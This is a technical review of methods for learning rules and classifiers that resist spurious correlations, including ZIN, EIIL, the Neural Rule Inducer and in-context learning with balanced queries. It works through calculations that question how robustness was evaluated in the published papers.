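### Two mechanisms, one pooled dataset

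The main objection to all these substitutes is that pooled data cannot, in general, reveal which features are causal. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this using an example with two yes-or-no features and two equally large environments.

In mechanism 1, X₁ is a coin flip and causes the label Y, which copies it 75% of the time. X₂ is an effect of Y and copies it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In mechanism 2, X₂ is the coin flip and causes Y, which copies it 85% of the time. X₁ is an effect of Y and copies it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

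| Share of examples in which the feature matches the label | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism 1: X₁ (cause) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Mechanism 1: X₂ (effect) | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Mechanism 2: X₁ (effect) | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Mechanism 2: X₂ (cause) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The two mechanisms produce the same pooled distribution. Under either one, both features match the label in 63.75% of examples, only X₁ matches in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. A learner that sees only pooled examples therefore can't distinguish the two cases, however large the sample. Lin and colleagues prove that an alternative mechanism of this kind exists for any pooled distribution in their setting.

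Mechanism 1 is Colored MNIST, with the digit as X₁ and colour as X₂. Lin and colleagues also built mechanism 2, in which colour determines the label and the digit is spurious. The table gives accuracy after the spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses.

| Method | Digit is the cause | Colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with true environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

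EIIL thus succeeded on Colored MNIST because its assumption that the stronger predictor is spurious was correct there. Arpit and colleagues assume the opposite. Each approach does well on data that fit its assumption, but which assumption is correct cannot be determined from pooled examples.

The result does not rule out learning from pooled data when there is reason to make such an assumption. For example, a rule learner allowed to assume that the true rule never errs can reject the stamp but not the antiviral prescription.

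### Information that settles the question

True environment labels identify the causal feature in Lin and colleagues' example, because it is the one whose match rate stays the same across environments. But two environments are not always enough. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives cases in which two candidate feature sets are invariant across two environments and a third environment rules one out.

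A causal graph also helps if it is known from another source, but learning it from the same pooled table raises the same problem. According to *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026), learning the graph this way requires assumptions about the noise, such as that it adds to the effect of the causes. The paper proves that data from two auxiliary environments can identify the graph under the weaker assumption that the model is invertible.

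Lin and colleagues suggest a cheaper kind of information, an additional variable Z such as the date or place of recording. Their method, ZIN, looks for a way to group examples by Z that makes the chosen features look as unstable as possible, and trains a predictor that does well despite this. Write H(Y | X) for the uncertainty about the label that remains once X is known, X_v for the invariant features, X_s for any one spurious feature and g(Z) for a grouping by Z. ZIN needs two conditions:

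- H(Y | X_v, g(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every grouping, so Z adds nothing about the label once the invariant features are known.
- H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, g(Z)) > 0 for some grouping, so every spurious feature has a grouping that exposes it.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for ZIN to find the invariant features. In the flu example, the admission date would qualify if the hospital had changed its ward policy while the doctors kept the same diagnostic rule. The ward would not qualify, because it is an effect of the diagnosis.

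Groups built from the labels violate the first condition. EIIL can produce such groups because it can assign each example to an environment separately. Putting all the positives in one environment and all the negatives in the other can make its objective just as large as separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. Every feature then looks unstable, including the true causes.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a quick check on constructed environments, which requires at least one feature to carry 0.05 nats (about 0.07 bits) of information about which environment an example is in. Otherwise, the paper's penalty for differences between environments has nothing to penalize. The check can detect useless groups, but a harmful split based on fever would pass it easily.

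ZIN's experiments used neural networks, not rule learners. In a synthetic task where the spurious feature weakened halfway through the recording period, ZIN reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment using only the time of each example. IRM with the true environments reached 85.5%, ordinary training 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. On house price data, Lin and colleagues trained on houses built up to 1950 and tested on later ones, using the year of construction as Z. ZIN's worst-case squared error was 0.48, compared with 0.67 for ordinary training and 0.68 for IRM with hand-made ten-year environments.

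The choice of Z also affected results on a task that involves identifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa held out for testing. ZIN scored 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate to the fact that climate directly helps predict land cover, which violates their conditions.

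## The view that resistance can be taught on synthetic tasks

Lin and colleagues' result means that a learner with only pooled data needs an assumption from outside the data. In the newest approach, a neural network learns that assumption from synthetic tasks. Researchers generate a very large number of small tasks, plant spurious features in them, and train one network to do well on all of them. They hope the network will learn a general procedure for ignoring such features that works on a real table without further training.

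The program that generates a synthetic task can also record which features are spurious, an annotation that real data lack. Suppose the network receives 50 records from an invented hospital where a stamp matches the diagnosis 90% of the time, and must then diagnose patients from another hospital where stamps are assigned at random. If it relies on the stamp, it gets half of those patients wrong, and training changes its weights to reduce such errors. In the next task the misleading feature might be a ward number, so memorising "ignore the stamp" doesn't help.

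Phua's Neural Rule Inducer, published in May 2026, applies the idea to DNF rules. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) trains a network that outputs only predictions, but its training tasks are closer to the hospital example.

### The Neural Rule Inducer's training tasks

A program generates each episode in five steps:

1. It picks 6 to 12 yes-or-no features and 24 to 48 examples.
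2. It draws a hidden DNF rule with one to six clauses. Each clause has one to four literals about different features, and a coin flip decides whether each literal is negated.
3. It fills in every feature of every example by a coin flip, then labels the examples with the hidden rule.
4. It adds three spurious features, whose relation to the label reverses between the first and second halves of the examples.
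5. It shuffles the examples, which hides the boundary between the halves.

The program can also delete some values or flip some labels. The table gives the probability that a spurious feature is true.

| Examples | First half | Second half | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Negative | 70% | 30% | 50% |

In each half of the episode, the feature or its negation matches the label 70% of the time. These correlations cancel out on average over the whole episode, which limits what the network can learn from these features.

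The examples often don't determine the hidden rule. Twelve features have 4,096 possible combinations, and an episode contains at most 48 examples. If the rule is a single clause of four literals, one example in 16 is positive on average, and about 21% of episodes with 24 examples contain no positives. Several rules usually fit the same examples, so the network has to learn which ones the generator is more likely to produce. Phua assumes that many real tasks also have short DNF descriptions, and offers no formal guarantee that the training will carry over to them.

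### How the network writes a rule

The network receives 17 statistics for each literal instead of feature names, so it can work on tables with new features. The statistics include how often the literal is true among positive examples, among negative examples and overall, how many of its values are missing, and how strongly it varies with other literals. The stamp at hospital A would be true in 90% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones. This part of the network would treat a glucose threshold with the same statistics identically.

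These averages leave out which patients each literal covers. Fever and chills could be equally common among flu patients and still belong to different clauses of the rule. A second part of the network therefore processes the individual examples and adds information from them to each literal's description.

The network then fills eight clause slots at once, because the order of clauses joined by OR does not matter. Each slot rescales the literal descriptions differently, which helps keep the slots from all producing the same clause. For each slot k, the network outputs a literal gate z_kj for every literal j and one clause gate w_k, all between 0 and 1. The gate z_kj sets how strongly the clause includes literal j, and w_k sets how strongly the rule includes the clause.

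To train the gates, Phua replaces AND and OR with smooth formulas:

C_k = Πⱼ [1 − z_kj · (1 − lⱼ)]

ŷ = 1 − Π_k (1 − w_k · C_k)

Here lⱼ is 1 if the literal is true for an example, 0 if it is false and 0.5 if its value is missing. C_k is the truth value of clause k, and ŷ is the prediction. Suppose a slot has gates of 0.9 for fever, 0.8 for cough and 0 for everything else. The clause value is 1 for a patient with both symptoms and 0.2 for a patient with a fever but no cough. Small changes in the gates cause small changes in the prediction, so training can adjust the gates gradually to reduce the error. The finished rule keeps only the clauses whose gate is at least 0.5.

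Training ran for 500 steps of 8,192 episodes each, about 4.1 million in total. The main loss compares the rule's predictions with the labels. Other terms spread the work across the slots and favor a best clause that is clearly true on positives and clearly false on negatives.

### The necessity and spuriousness losses

Phua adds two losses because accurate predictions alone don't show whether a literal is causal or merely correlated with the label:

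necessity loss = average over positive examples of Σ_k r_k · C′_k

spuriousness loss = average over positive examples of |ŷ − ŷ′|

To compute the necessity loss, the program flips the literals that the rule has selected and recalculates each clause's truth value, C′_k. If a clause stays true, the loss rises, because the selected literals were apparently not needed. Clauses that were true before the flip get a larger weight, r_k. To compute the spuriousness loss, the program flips the literals that the rule supposedly ignores and recalculates the prediction, ŷ′. The loss rises if the prediction changes.

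Both losses test whether the rule depends on a literal, not whether the label does. If the rule is "stamp → flu" and its gate is 1, flipping the stamp makes the clause false, so the necessity loss is zero, as it is for the true clause "fever AND cough". The spuriousness loss doesn't penalize the stamp either, because it flips only literals with low gates. If the stamp's gate were 0.1, this loss would push it towards 0, but at 0.9 the stamp would count as selected and the loss would not apply to it.

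The two losses therefore make the gates more decisive without favouring causal literals over spurious ones. A more direct test would flip a literal and recalculate the label with the hidden rule. Flipping fever would change some patients' diagnoses, while flipping the stamp would change none. The generator could run this test because it has the hidden rule, but the published losses keep the original labels.

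### Recovery, noise and real tables

The network recovers 99.5% of one-literal rules and 24.0% of rules with four clauses of three literals. Adding clauses lowers recovery more than adding literals does. Recovery is 81.7% for one clause of three literals, but 34.2% for four clauses of one literal each. Phua explains that each new clause is a separate pattern to discover, while a longer clause only requires a more precise choice of literals within one pattern.

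The high prediction accuracy in this test is limited evidence of rule learning. A rule such as "A OR B OR C OR D" is true for 15 of every 16 random examples, so always answering "yes" would be right 94% of the time.

The network does well when labels are noisy. With 30% of the labels flipped at random, its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.4%, while RIPPER's fell from 98.4% to 70.3% and a decision tree's from 100% to 69.9%. RIPPER and the tree were more accurate until about 15% of the labels were flipped. The tree ran with default settings, which let it grow until it fit every training label, and 69.9% is about what a tree would score if it reproduced all the flipped labels. A pruned tree would be a fairer comparison. The test also doesn't measure resistance to spurious features, because random flips weaken the evidence for every literal, whereas a spurious feature adds strong evidence for the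 wrong one.

On 14 real datasets, the network averaged 69.7% without further training. The best of eight baselines, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), averaged 82.7%. The EBM is the same kind of model as Caruana and colleagues' later pneumonia model. Every method used about 20% of each dataset to find its rule or fit its model and was tested on the rest.

| Dataset | Yes-or-no features | RIPPER | EBM | Neural Rule Inducer |
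|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 66.8% | 66.9% | 68.0% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 88.3% | 93.0% | 88.3% |
| Congressional votes | 32 | 91.6% | 87.4% | 88.3% |
| Car evaluation | 21 | 90.3% | 81.2% | 51.2% |
| Hepatitis | 32 | 20.6% | 81.2% | 55.9% |
| Mean of all 14 | | 75.5% | 82.7% | 69.7% |

The network had the highest score of all nine methods on diabetes, one of only two datasets with no more features than the training episodes. On at least four others, including hepatitis, it did worse than a model that always gives the more common answer. When a dataset has more features than the training episodes, the part of the network that reads individual examples needs extra weights, which start out random and untrained. Phua calls this a pragmatic approximation. Some datasets also need more complicated rules than the generator produces.

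The rules are easy to read. For diabetes, the network produced "glucose above the median AND age above the median". Its rule for Spambase, a collection of e-mails, is more troubling because it classifies a message as spam if the words "hp", "hpl", "george" and "meeting" all appear no more often than in the median message. George Forman of Hewlett-Packard Labs donated the dataset, so three of these words identify mail from his workplace. Those words are rare in most other inboxes, where the rule would classify almost any message that doesn't mention a meeting as spam. The problem couldn't be detected from the data alone, since all the legitimate mail came from one organisation, but the synthetic training didn't prevent it either.

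### Training with shifted queries

Harutyunyan and colleagues train a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to classify images by in-context learning. The network receives labelled examples followed by an unlabelled image, and predicts that image's label without changing its weights. Their first task is Waterbirds, the waterbird and landbird photographs mentioned earlier, in which the background usually matches the bird during training.

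The standard approach trains on sequences of the form

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, xₙ₊₁

where the network must predict each label from what comes before it. This has two weaknesses here. If every sequence comes from the same bird task, the network can store the answer in its weights and ignore the examples. And if the background correlation holds for the queries too, using the background improves the score.

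To discourage memorisation, the researchers shuffle the 768 numbers that a separate pretrained network produces for each image. Each training sequence gets its own random order, which all its images share. A number that carries information about the beak may be in position 12 in one sequence and position 600 in the next, so the network being trained has to infer from the labelled examples which positions matter.

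To discourage the network from using the background, they draw the queries from a different distribution than the labelled examples. In the examples, 90% of the birds of each kind appear on their usual background. In the queries, each combination of bird and background is equally common. The background therefore predicts the labels of the examples but not those of the queries, so relying on it raises the network's loss. The Neural Rule Inducer has no such queries, because its training checks each rule on the same examples that produced it.

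A single query at the end of each sequence would make training slow, and asking the network to predict the labelled examples along the way would again reward use of the background. The researchers instead insert a balanced query after every example:

x₁, y₁, q₁, x₂, y₂, q₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, qₙ

The network makes a prediction for each query qᵢ using only the i examples before it. A mask hides each query from the rest of the sequence, so the queries can't influence one another. The loss is the average error on the queries alone. One pass through a sequence trains the network to classify after every number of examples from 1 to 512.

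### Results on the training task

The researchers found that the original Waterbirds images were a mild test. With 512 training examples, a linear classifier could identify the kind of bird from the image descriptions with about 95% accuracy, but the background with only about 65%. They therefore made a harder version, Waterbirds-severe, by adding a fixed vector to the descriptions of images with one background and subtracting it from the descriptions of images with the other. A linear classifier could then identify the background perfectly.

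The table gives worst-group accuracy with 512 labelled examples. The lowest three methods learned from those examples alone.

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sequences | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard sequences, shuffled coordinates | 92.6% | 77.5% |
| Balanced queries | 86.9% | 82.1% |
| Balanced queries, shuffled coordinates | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 75.7% |
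| Group DRO | 91.1% | 86.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.4% | 71.2% |

On the original images, balanced queries add nothing once the coordinates are shuffled, and copying the label of the most similar example works best. On the severe version, balanced queries raise the shuffled network's accuracy by almost 13 points, above that of Group DRO. Without shuffling, the network scores about as well with four examples as with 512, which suggests that it has memorised the task.

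The comparison favours the in-context learner because its training sequences drew on the whole training set of 4,795 images. Harutyunyan and colleagues checked for memorised information by randomly rotating the image descriptions at test time, and accuracy hardly changed. They chose settings by test accuracy, but report that choosing them on held-out data made no significant difference.

The same approach worked on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was sex. With shuffled coordinates, balanced queries raised worst-group accuracy from 26.0% to 68.5%.

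### Failure to transfer

When no feature was spurious, the network trained on Waterbirds did well on some unfamiliar tasks, telling apart pairs of bird species with 99.7% accuracy and pairs of amphibian or mammal categories with 98.5%. But on Waterbirds-severe, it classified every image correctly if the background matched the bird and misclassified all the others.

The researchers found a partial explanation for this failure by reversing the original task, so that the network had to identify the background and the bird was the spurious feature. Overall accuracy was 54.4% and worst-group accuracy was 9.3%. Even when the examples contained no correlation between bird and background, overall accuracy was only 58.5%. Measurements inside the network showed that information about the background faded from layer to layer. The network had apparently learned to discard this kind of background information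 rather than to work out which feature was spurious in a new task.

The researchers then trained a network on many tasks using photographs from iNaturalist, a collection that covers thousands of species and other natural categories. In each task, the network must distinguish two categories. To create a spurious feature, the program picks up to 199 of each image's 768 coordinates and swaps their values between 10% of the images in one category and 10% in the other. These coordinates therefore predict the correct label for most examples and the wrong one for the rest. Among the queries, the program swaps the values in half of the images, which removes the correlation. The researchers used 191 categories for training and set aside 48 for testing.

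One smaller change was to replace a quarter of the queries with copies of earlier examples, which teaches the network to look back for a match. With this change, typical runs got past their initial plateau after about 3,000 training steps instead of 10,000. The other change, used in the best version, gives the network the value of the spurious feature for every labelled example, so a user would have to supply that annotation for each new task.

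On pairs of unseen categories, this version reached 99.1% accuracy on the images with swapped coordinates. Group DRO scored 99.0%, ordinary training 98.4%, and a network trained on standard shuffled sequences 98.2%. Differences this small are little evidence of a special ability to resist spurious features.

Transfer to the bird tasks is more informative. The next table gives worst-group accuracy with 256 labelled examples. The two in-context learners were trained only on iNaturalist.

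| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced queries, best version | 92.2% | 2.3% |
| Balanced queries, no shuffling | 84.6% | 63.8% |
| Ordinary training | 88.1% | 65.4% |
| Group DRO | 89.8% | 78.6% |

On the original bird images, the best version did about as well as a network trained on Waterbirds itself (92.5%). On the severe version of those images, it failed almost completely, even though it was also given the background of every labelled example. Transfer stayed good until the added background vector reached about 40% of the average length of an image description.

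Harutyunyan and colleagues suspect that the network specialised in the swapped coordinates and couldn't handle one strong signal spread across the whole description. They don't know why shuffling, which helps on the other tests, makes this failure worse. The result fits Lin and colleagues' impossibility argument. Training on synthetic tasks can supply the assumption that pooled data don't provide, but in these experiments the assumption held only for spurious features similar to those in training.

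A rule inducer could use the same kind of training. It would write a rule from correlated examples, and the loss would measure the rule's accuracy on balanced examples. Synthetic spurious features might be easier to vary widely enough in yes-or-no tables than in images, but the tasks would still have to include the kinds of correlation found in real data.

### Language models as rule proposers

Language models have also been trained on other data before they see a new table, but that data was text, so they can use the names of the features. A model given the name "respiratory-clinic stamp" might infer that the stamp came after the diagnosis. Phua objects that language models may propose concepts that can't be measured, and gives the Neural Rule Inducer only the data.

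The closest test of such a system uses CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes of blocks. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) explains that images in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The planted feature is the large cube's colour, which is always grey in the training and validation images but can be any colour in the test images. A rule that requires the large cube to be grey therefore works on the training and validation images but fails on test images where the cube is another colour.

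*Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines Qwen-7B, a model that reads images and text, with an ILP system. Qwen lists facts about the images and drafts a rule. The ILP system keeps only the form of the draft, such as "? are ?", and looks for facts that complete it and fit the examples. The researchers repeated this for 60 groups of five images from each class and kept the most frequent rule. This vote can remove an occasional misreading of an image, but it can't remove the grey cubes, because they appear in every group.

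| Method | Validation, cubes still grey | Test, any colour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen answers directly | 54.8% | 51.6% |
| Qwen writes the rules itself | 34.4% | 35.9% |
| Qwen with the ILP system | 88.4% | 81.9% |
| NEUMANN | 96.7% | 97.4% |

*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) measures robustness by the gap between the two scores. By that measure, Qwen is more robust when it writes the rules itself than with the ILP system, but only because its accuracy is close to the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. The combined system's drop of 6.5 points suggests some reliance on colour. The drop doesn't measure how often "grey" entered a rule, since Qwen also made mistakes when applying the rules to new images. NEUMANN, an earlier system that also learns logical rules, shows no drop, but it relies on hand-written background knowledge and an image reader trained on similar scenes.

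Not every experiment with this dataset tests resistance. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) uses the validation images as its test set and acknowledges that this turns the problem into a standard classification task.

A language model's prior knowledge can also lead it to the wrong rule. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had four models propose hypotheses about invented datasets and measured how much of the true relationship they found. On simple college admission tasks, all four scored above 50% before they saw any data, because the true rules were plausible, such as admitting students with an A in maths. *HypoBench* then reversed the rules, so that an F led to admission. Three of the four models still found simple reversed rules from the data, but the average score on complicated ones was below 15%. Prior knowledge is therefore most useful when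 the true rule sounds plausible and the spurious one doesn't, which makes the clinic stamp a hard case because it sounds plausible too.

Scores also fell as the researchers added irrelevant features, from 93.8% to 38.3% for a DeepSeek model and from 75.0% to 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini. The score is the share of true features the model found, multiplied by how correctly it described their relation to the outcome, so the drop could come from missed features, wrong descriptions or both. All four models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

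Recovering the exact rule can be difficult even without misleading features. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), a language model classified objects with 93.4% accuracy towards the end of the tasks, but gave a rule equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases. A Bayesian model that compares possible rules did so in 82.4%.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on much larger tables. Its 15 synthetic datasets each have 53 to 65 features and one million to ten million rows. Some features are decoys that have no effect on the outcome but correlate with a true cause because they share a cause with it. The evaluator checks each proposed hypothesis by changing the features in the hidden causal model and measuring the effect on the outcome.

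This check supported 18% of the distinct hypotheses the model proposed when it saw only summaries and 1,000 sample rows, 31% when it could analyse the whole table with Claude Code, and 47% when it used HypAgent, the paper's own system. A hypothesis about a true cause also fails if it gets the form of the relationship wrong or misses the size of the effect by more than 10%, so these percentages don't measure how often the model chose a decoy. HypAgent missed 172 true mechanisms, failing to find the relevant variable for 53 and misjudging the form or size of the effect for the other 119.

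HypAgent also has a direct defence against decoys. Before accepting a hypothesis, it adjusts for the 12 features most correlated with the proposed cause, and rejects the hypothesis if the remaining effect is two percentage points or less. If the shared cause is among those 12, the decoy's apparent effect should mostly disappear. Removing the whole refinement stage, which includes this check, cut the share of supported hypotheses from 47% to 16%. But that stage also works out thresholds and conditions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of the adjustment.

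## What the injected features teach and what the tests show

Phua presents the Neural Rule Inducer as robust to spurious correlations, based on three features injected into every training episode, a loss meant to favour causal literals, and a test with up to 32 distractors. But the injected features carry no information about the label once the examples are shuffled. The loss treats causal and spurious literals alike, and a rule made entirely of distractors could come close to the best reported test score.

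### What remains after shuffling

An injected feature matches the label 30% of the time in one half of a training episode and 70% of the time in the other. Phua writes that shuffling should make each injected feature independent of the label, and that the network must then learn to identify features that do well in one environment and badly in the other. The published probabilities also imply, though the paper does not derive this, that the injected features are independent of the label even when taken together, so no combination of them helps to predict it.

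Take k injected features, and suppose that m of them are true for some example. The example is equally likely to come from either half, so

P(s₁, …, s_k | Y = 1) = ½ · 0.3ᵐ · 0.7ᵏ⁻ᵐ + ½ · 0.7ᵐ · 0.3ᵏ⁻ᵐ

P(s₁, …, s_k | Y = 0) = ½ · 0.7ᵐ · 0.3ᵏ⁻ᵐ + ½ · 0.3ᵐ · 0.7ᵏ⁻ᵐ

The two lines contain the same terms in a different order. For example, with three features, all three are true in 18.5% of positive examples and 18.5% of negative ones.

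Adding the causal features doesn't change this, because they are coin flips in both halves and affect the injected features only through the label. The same probabilities therefore hold for every combination of causal features. On average, no formula that includes an injected feature predicts the label better than the best formula without one. Tanaka and colleagues' condition for harm requires the spurious feature to add information about the label during training, which the injected features never do. They are spurious within each half, but in the shuffled episode they behave like the even patient number.

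One trace of the two halves remains in that the injected features are correlated with one another, because they all reverse together. Each is true 70% or 30% of the time, depending on the half and the label, so any two have a covariance of 0.2² = 0.04. Dividing by the variance of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.16.

That is hard to see in 24 to 48 examples, where the correlation between two unrelated features has a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.20. A test at the 5% level would detect the correlation between a given pair in only about 12% to 20% of episodes, and would need about 300 examples to detect it 80% of the time. The network receives each literal's average co-occurrence with all the others, but for an injected feature this average combines two correlated partners with 6 to 12 unrelated ones. The clue also wouldn't be much use on real patients, because their true symptoms tend to occur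 together too.

An injected feature can still match the labels closely by luck, though this is slightly less likely than with coin flips. In an episode of 36 examples, its match rate has a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points around 50%, compared with 8.3 for an ordinary irrelevant feature. The difference comes from the fixed split into halves. Many episodes already contain irrelevant features, because a short rule leaves most of the 6 to 12 original features unused. The injection adds three more for the network to ignore, which are marginally easier to ignore than the others.

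A stamp that matches 90% of diagnoses is a different problem. An injected feature would have to be more than five standard deviations above its average to match that well in 36 examples. So a literal that strong in training almost always belongs to the hidden rule. If anything, this teaches the network to rely on strong predictors. Arpit and colleagues also assume that strong predictors are reliable, which at hospital A leads to choosing the stamp.

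### The necessity loss in a worked example

The necessity loss penalises a clause that stays true on a positive example after the program flips the clause's selected literals. If all the selected literals were true before the flip, the clause's value afterwards is the product of (1 − gate) over those literals. With gates of 0.9, that value is 0.1 for one literal and 0.01 for two, whether or not the literals are causal.

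Flipping all the selected literals at once can also hide an unnecessary literal when another one is necessary. The clause "fever AND stamp" becomes false as soon as fever changes, so the result doesn't show whether the stamp was necessary.

The necessity loss can even be lower for a spurious rule than for the true one. Suppose the true rule is A OR B, where A and B are coin flips, and all selected gates equal 1. Half of the network's clause slots contain A and the other half contain B. In two thirds of the positive examples, only one of the two literals is true, and flipping makes the clauses with the other literal true. Those clauses have 27% of the weight, so the loss averages 0.18. If every slot instead contains a stamp that is true for 90% of the positives, flipping makes the clauses true only for the 10% without a stamp, and the loss averages 0.10.

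In this example, the prediction loss correctly favours A OR B, because that rule makes no errors. The added loss works against this.

### The distractor test

Phua's distractor test adds 0, 4, 8, 16 or 32 features to each episode. A distractor of strength ρ is true for a share ρ of the positive examples and a share 1 − ρ of the negative ones, with ρ ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. Strengths of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally informative because a rule can negate a literal. Accuracy stays above 92% in every setting. With 32 distractors, it is 97.6% at strength 0.9 and 96.7% at strength 0.1. Phua attributes this to the model learning to ignore the noise.

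Unlike the injected features, these distractors give a learner good reason to use them. A distractor of strength 0.9 matches the diagnosis 90% of the time, while fever would match it 69% of the time if the hidden rule had the same form as the flu rule and each of the four symptoms were a coin flip.

But high accuracy is also what a network would achieve by using them. Consider a majority vote of three distractors:

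(d₁ AND d₂) OR (d₁ AND d₃) OR (d₂ AND d₃)

At strength 0.9, at least two of the three are right with probability 3 · 0.9² · 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%. This rule contains no true literal, yet it scores within half a point of the best figure Phua quotes. Longer rules do better. Phua's model card for the network, *Neural Rule Inducer (NRI)* (2026), gives a maximum of eight clauses with four literals each, which is just enough to use each of the 32 distractors once. Such a rule would be right about 99.9% of the time.

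All of this assumes that the distractors follow the label in the scoring examples as they do in the examples used to find the rule. Phua's paper does not say whether they do, but it describes adding distractors to each episode with a single strength and mentions no change before scoring, so the simplest reading is that the relation persists. During training, too, the program scores each rule on the examples that produced it. The paper's heatmap shows accuracy for each number and strength of distractors but not which literals the rules contain. The model card names an evaluation script only for the real datasets and lists the full evaluation harness as private, so it doesn't settle whether the relation persists.

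The network may have used the distractors. It scored 97.6% with 32 strong distractors in the distractor test, compared with 92.3% in the label-noise test when no labels were flipped. If it had ignored the distractors, adding them would not have raised its accuracy by five points. This is weak evidence, though, because the two tests may have used different rules or numbers of examples.

Strength 0.5 is the informative setting, because distractors are then random and can't help on new examples. With the number of distractors fixed, a network that ignores them should score the same at strengths 0.5 and 0.9. A higher score at 0.9 would mean that the distractors contributed. Phua's heatmap covers strength 0.5, but in the text Phua reports only that accuracy is above 92% at every setting.

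That is still an achievement if the scoring examples were new. With 32 distractors of strength 0.6 and equally common labels, the best possible predictor using only the distractors would be right about 87% of the time. Scores above 92% at such strengths suggest that the network finds true literals among many irrelevant or weakly related features, which fits what its training tasks teach. If the scoring examples were the same ones that produced the rule, some of the accuracy could come from chance matches.

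### What the ablation leaves out

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what difference the part makes. Phua's ablation removes three losses in turn and measures average accuracy on the real datasets:

| Version | Accuracy | Clauses per rule | Literals per clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 74.8% ± 3.8 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Without the necessity loss | 74.1% ± 4.7 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| Without the margin loss | 72.0% ± 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
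| Without slot balancing | 73.3% ± 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

Dropping the necessity loss lowers the score by 0.7 points, far less than the spread of the score with or without it. The size of the rules hardly changes. Phua writes that the network selects more spurious literals without this loss but gives no count. Nobody could count them directly on these datasets, because the true rules are unknown.

No version leaves out the injected features. The experiments therefore can't show whether the injection has any effect, good or bad.

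The full system's 74.8% is also five points above the 69.7% in Phua's main comparison. The paper says the main comparison used about 20% of each dataset to find the rule, while *Neural Rule Inducer (NRI)* gives about 4%. The released network scores 75.6% with 20%. If the ablation also used 20%, that would explain most of the gap. The network's real-data results would then be somewhat better than the main comparison suggests, particularly if the other methods did have 20%.

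### Tests that would settle the question

The most direct test is to find a rule using examples where the distractors follow the label, then freeze the rule and score it on new examples where the distractors don't. The hidden rule and the true features' frequencies should stay the same. The table shows how three possible rules would score if the distractors had strength 0.9 when the network produced the rule.

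| Induced rule | Relation persists | Distractors random | Relation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority vote of three distractors | 97.2% | 50% | 2.8% |
| Majority vote of the true rule and two distractors | 99% | 75% | 19% |

The last row shows why finding the right literals isn't enough. If the true rule is a single clause, a DNF can express this vote in three clauses that include every true literal. This DNF is almost perfect while the relation persists, but wrong four times out of five after the relation reverses.

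In a synthetic task, the distractors are known, so the program can count the rules that contain one, which would show where a failure comes from. It should also flip the distractors and record how often the prediction changes, because a redundant literal can be harmless, like the spurious feature at the root of the full tree in the earlier example. Cornelio and Thost argued that existing ways of evaluating rule learners fall short, and they built a tool that generates test datasets and offers new performance metrics for neural systems.

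Work on foundation models, which learn from a large body of data and are then adapted to new tasks, offers a wider precedent. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how such a model adapts to synthetic datasets generated from a postulated world model. It measures whether the foundation model's inductive bias, its preference among the answers that fit the data, agrees with the world model. A similar test for a rule inducer would use a dataset containing a true rule and a spurious feature that is stronger than any single literal in that rule.

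The test has to give the network enough examples to succeed. With 32 distractors of strength 0.9, the chance that at least one of them matches every label is 93% in an episode of 24 examples, 52% with 36 and 18% with 48. If one does, "d₁ → yes" fits the data perfectly and is at least as short as the true rule, so choosing it would not show poor judgement. Votes among three distractors are harder to rule out. With 36 examples, about 1,800 of the 4,960 possible votes would fit perfectly on average.

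Several hundred examples and short hidden rules would make the test fairer. With 400 examples, the expected number of perfect three-distractor votes drops to about 0.06. Some longer distractor-only rules would still fit, but a learner that prefers short rules would favor the short hidden rule. Phua has already run the network on up to 512 examples to measure its speed.

Phua's distractors also make errors independently of one another, so a vote of three is more accurate than one alone. Columns in a hospital table that all depend on the same ward policy would tend to be wrong about the same patients. A thorough test would include both distractors with independent errors and distractors with shared errors.

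Retraining the network without the injected features would show what they contribute. Deleting them also makes every episode smaller, so replacing them with three coin flips is a cleaner control. The independence result predicts that this version would do about as well as the published one when the distractors reverse. Training takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics card, according to the model card. Several runs with different random seeds would show whether any gap between the two versions exceeds the usual variation.

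### Balanced queries for a rule inducer

Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid the problem with the injected features because the background in their training examples actually predicts the label, and relying on it leads to errors on their balanced queries.

They also trained the same network with and without balanced queries, the kind of comparison that Phua's paper lacks. They can therefore credit the queries with the gain of almost 13 points on Waterbirds-severe.

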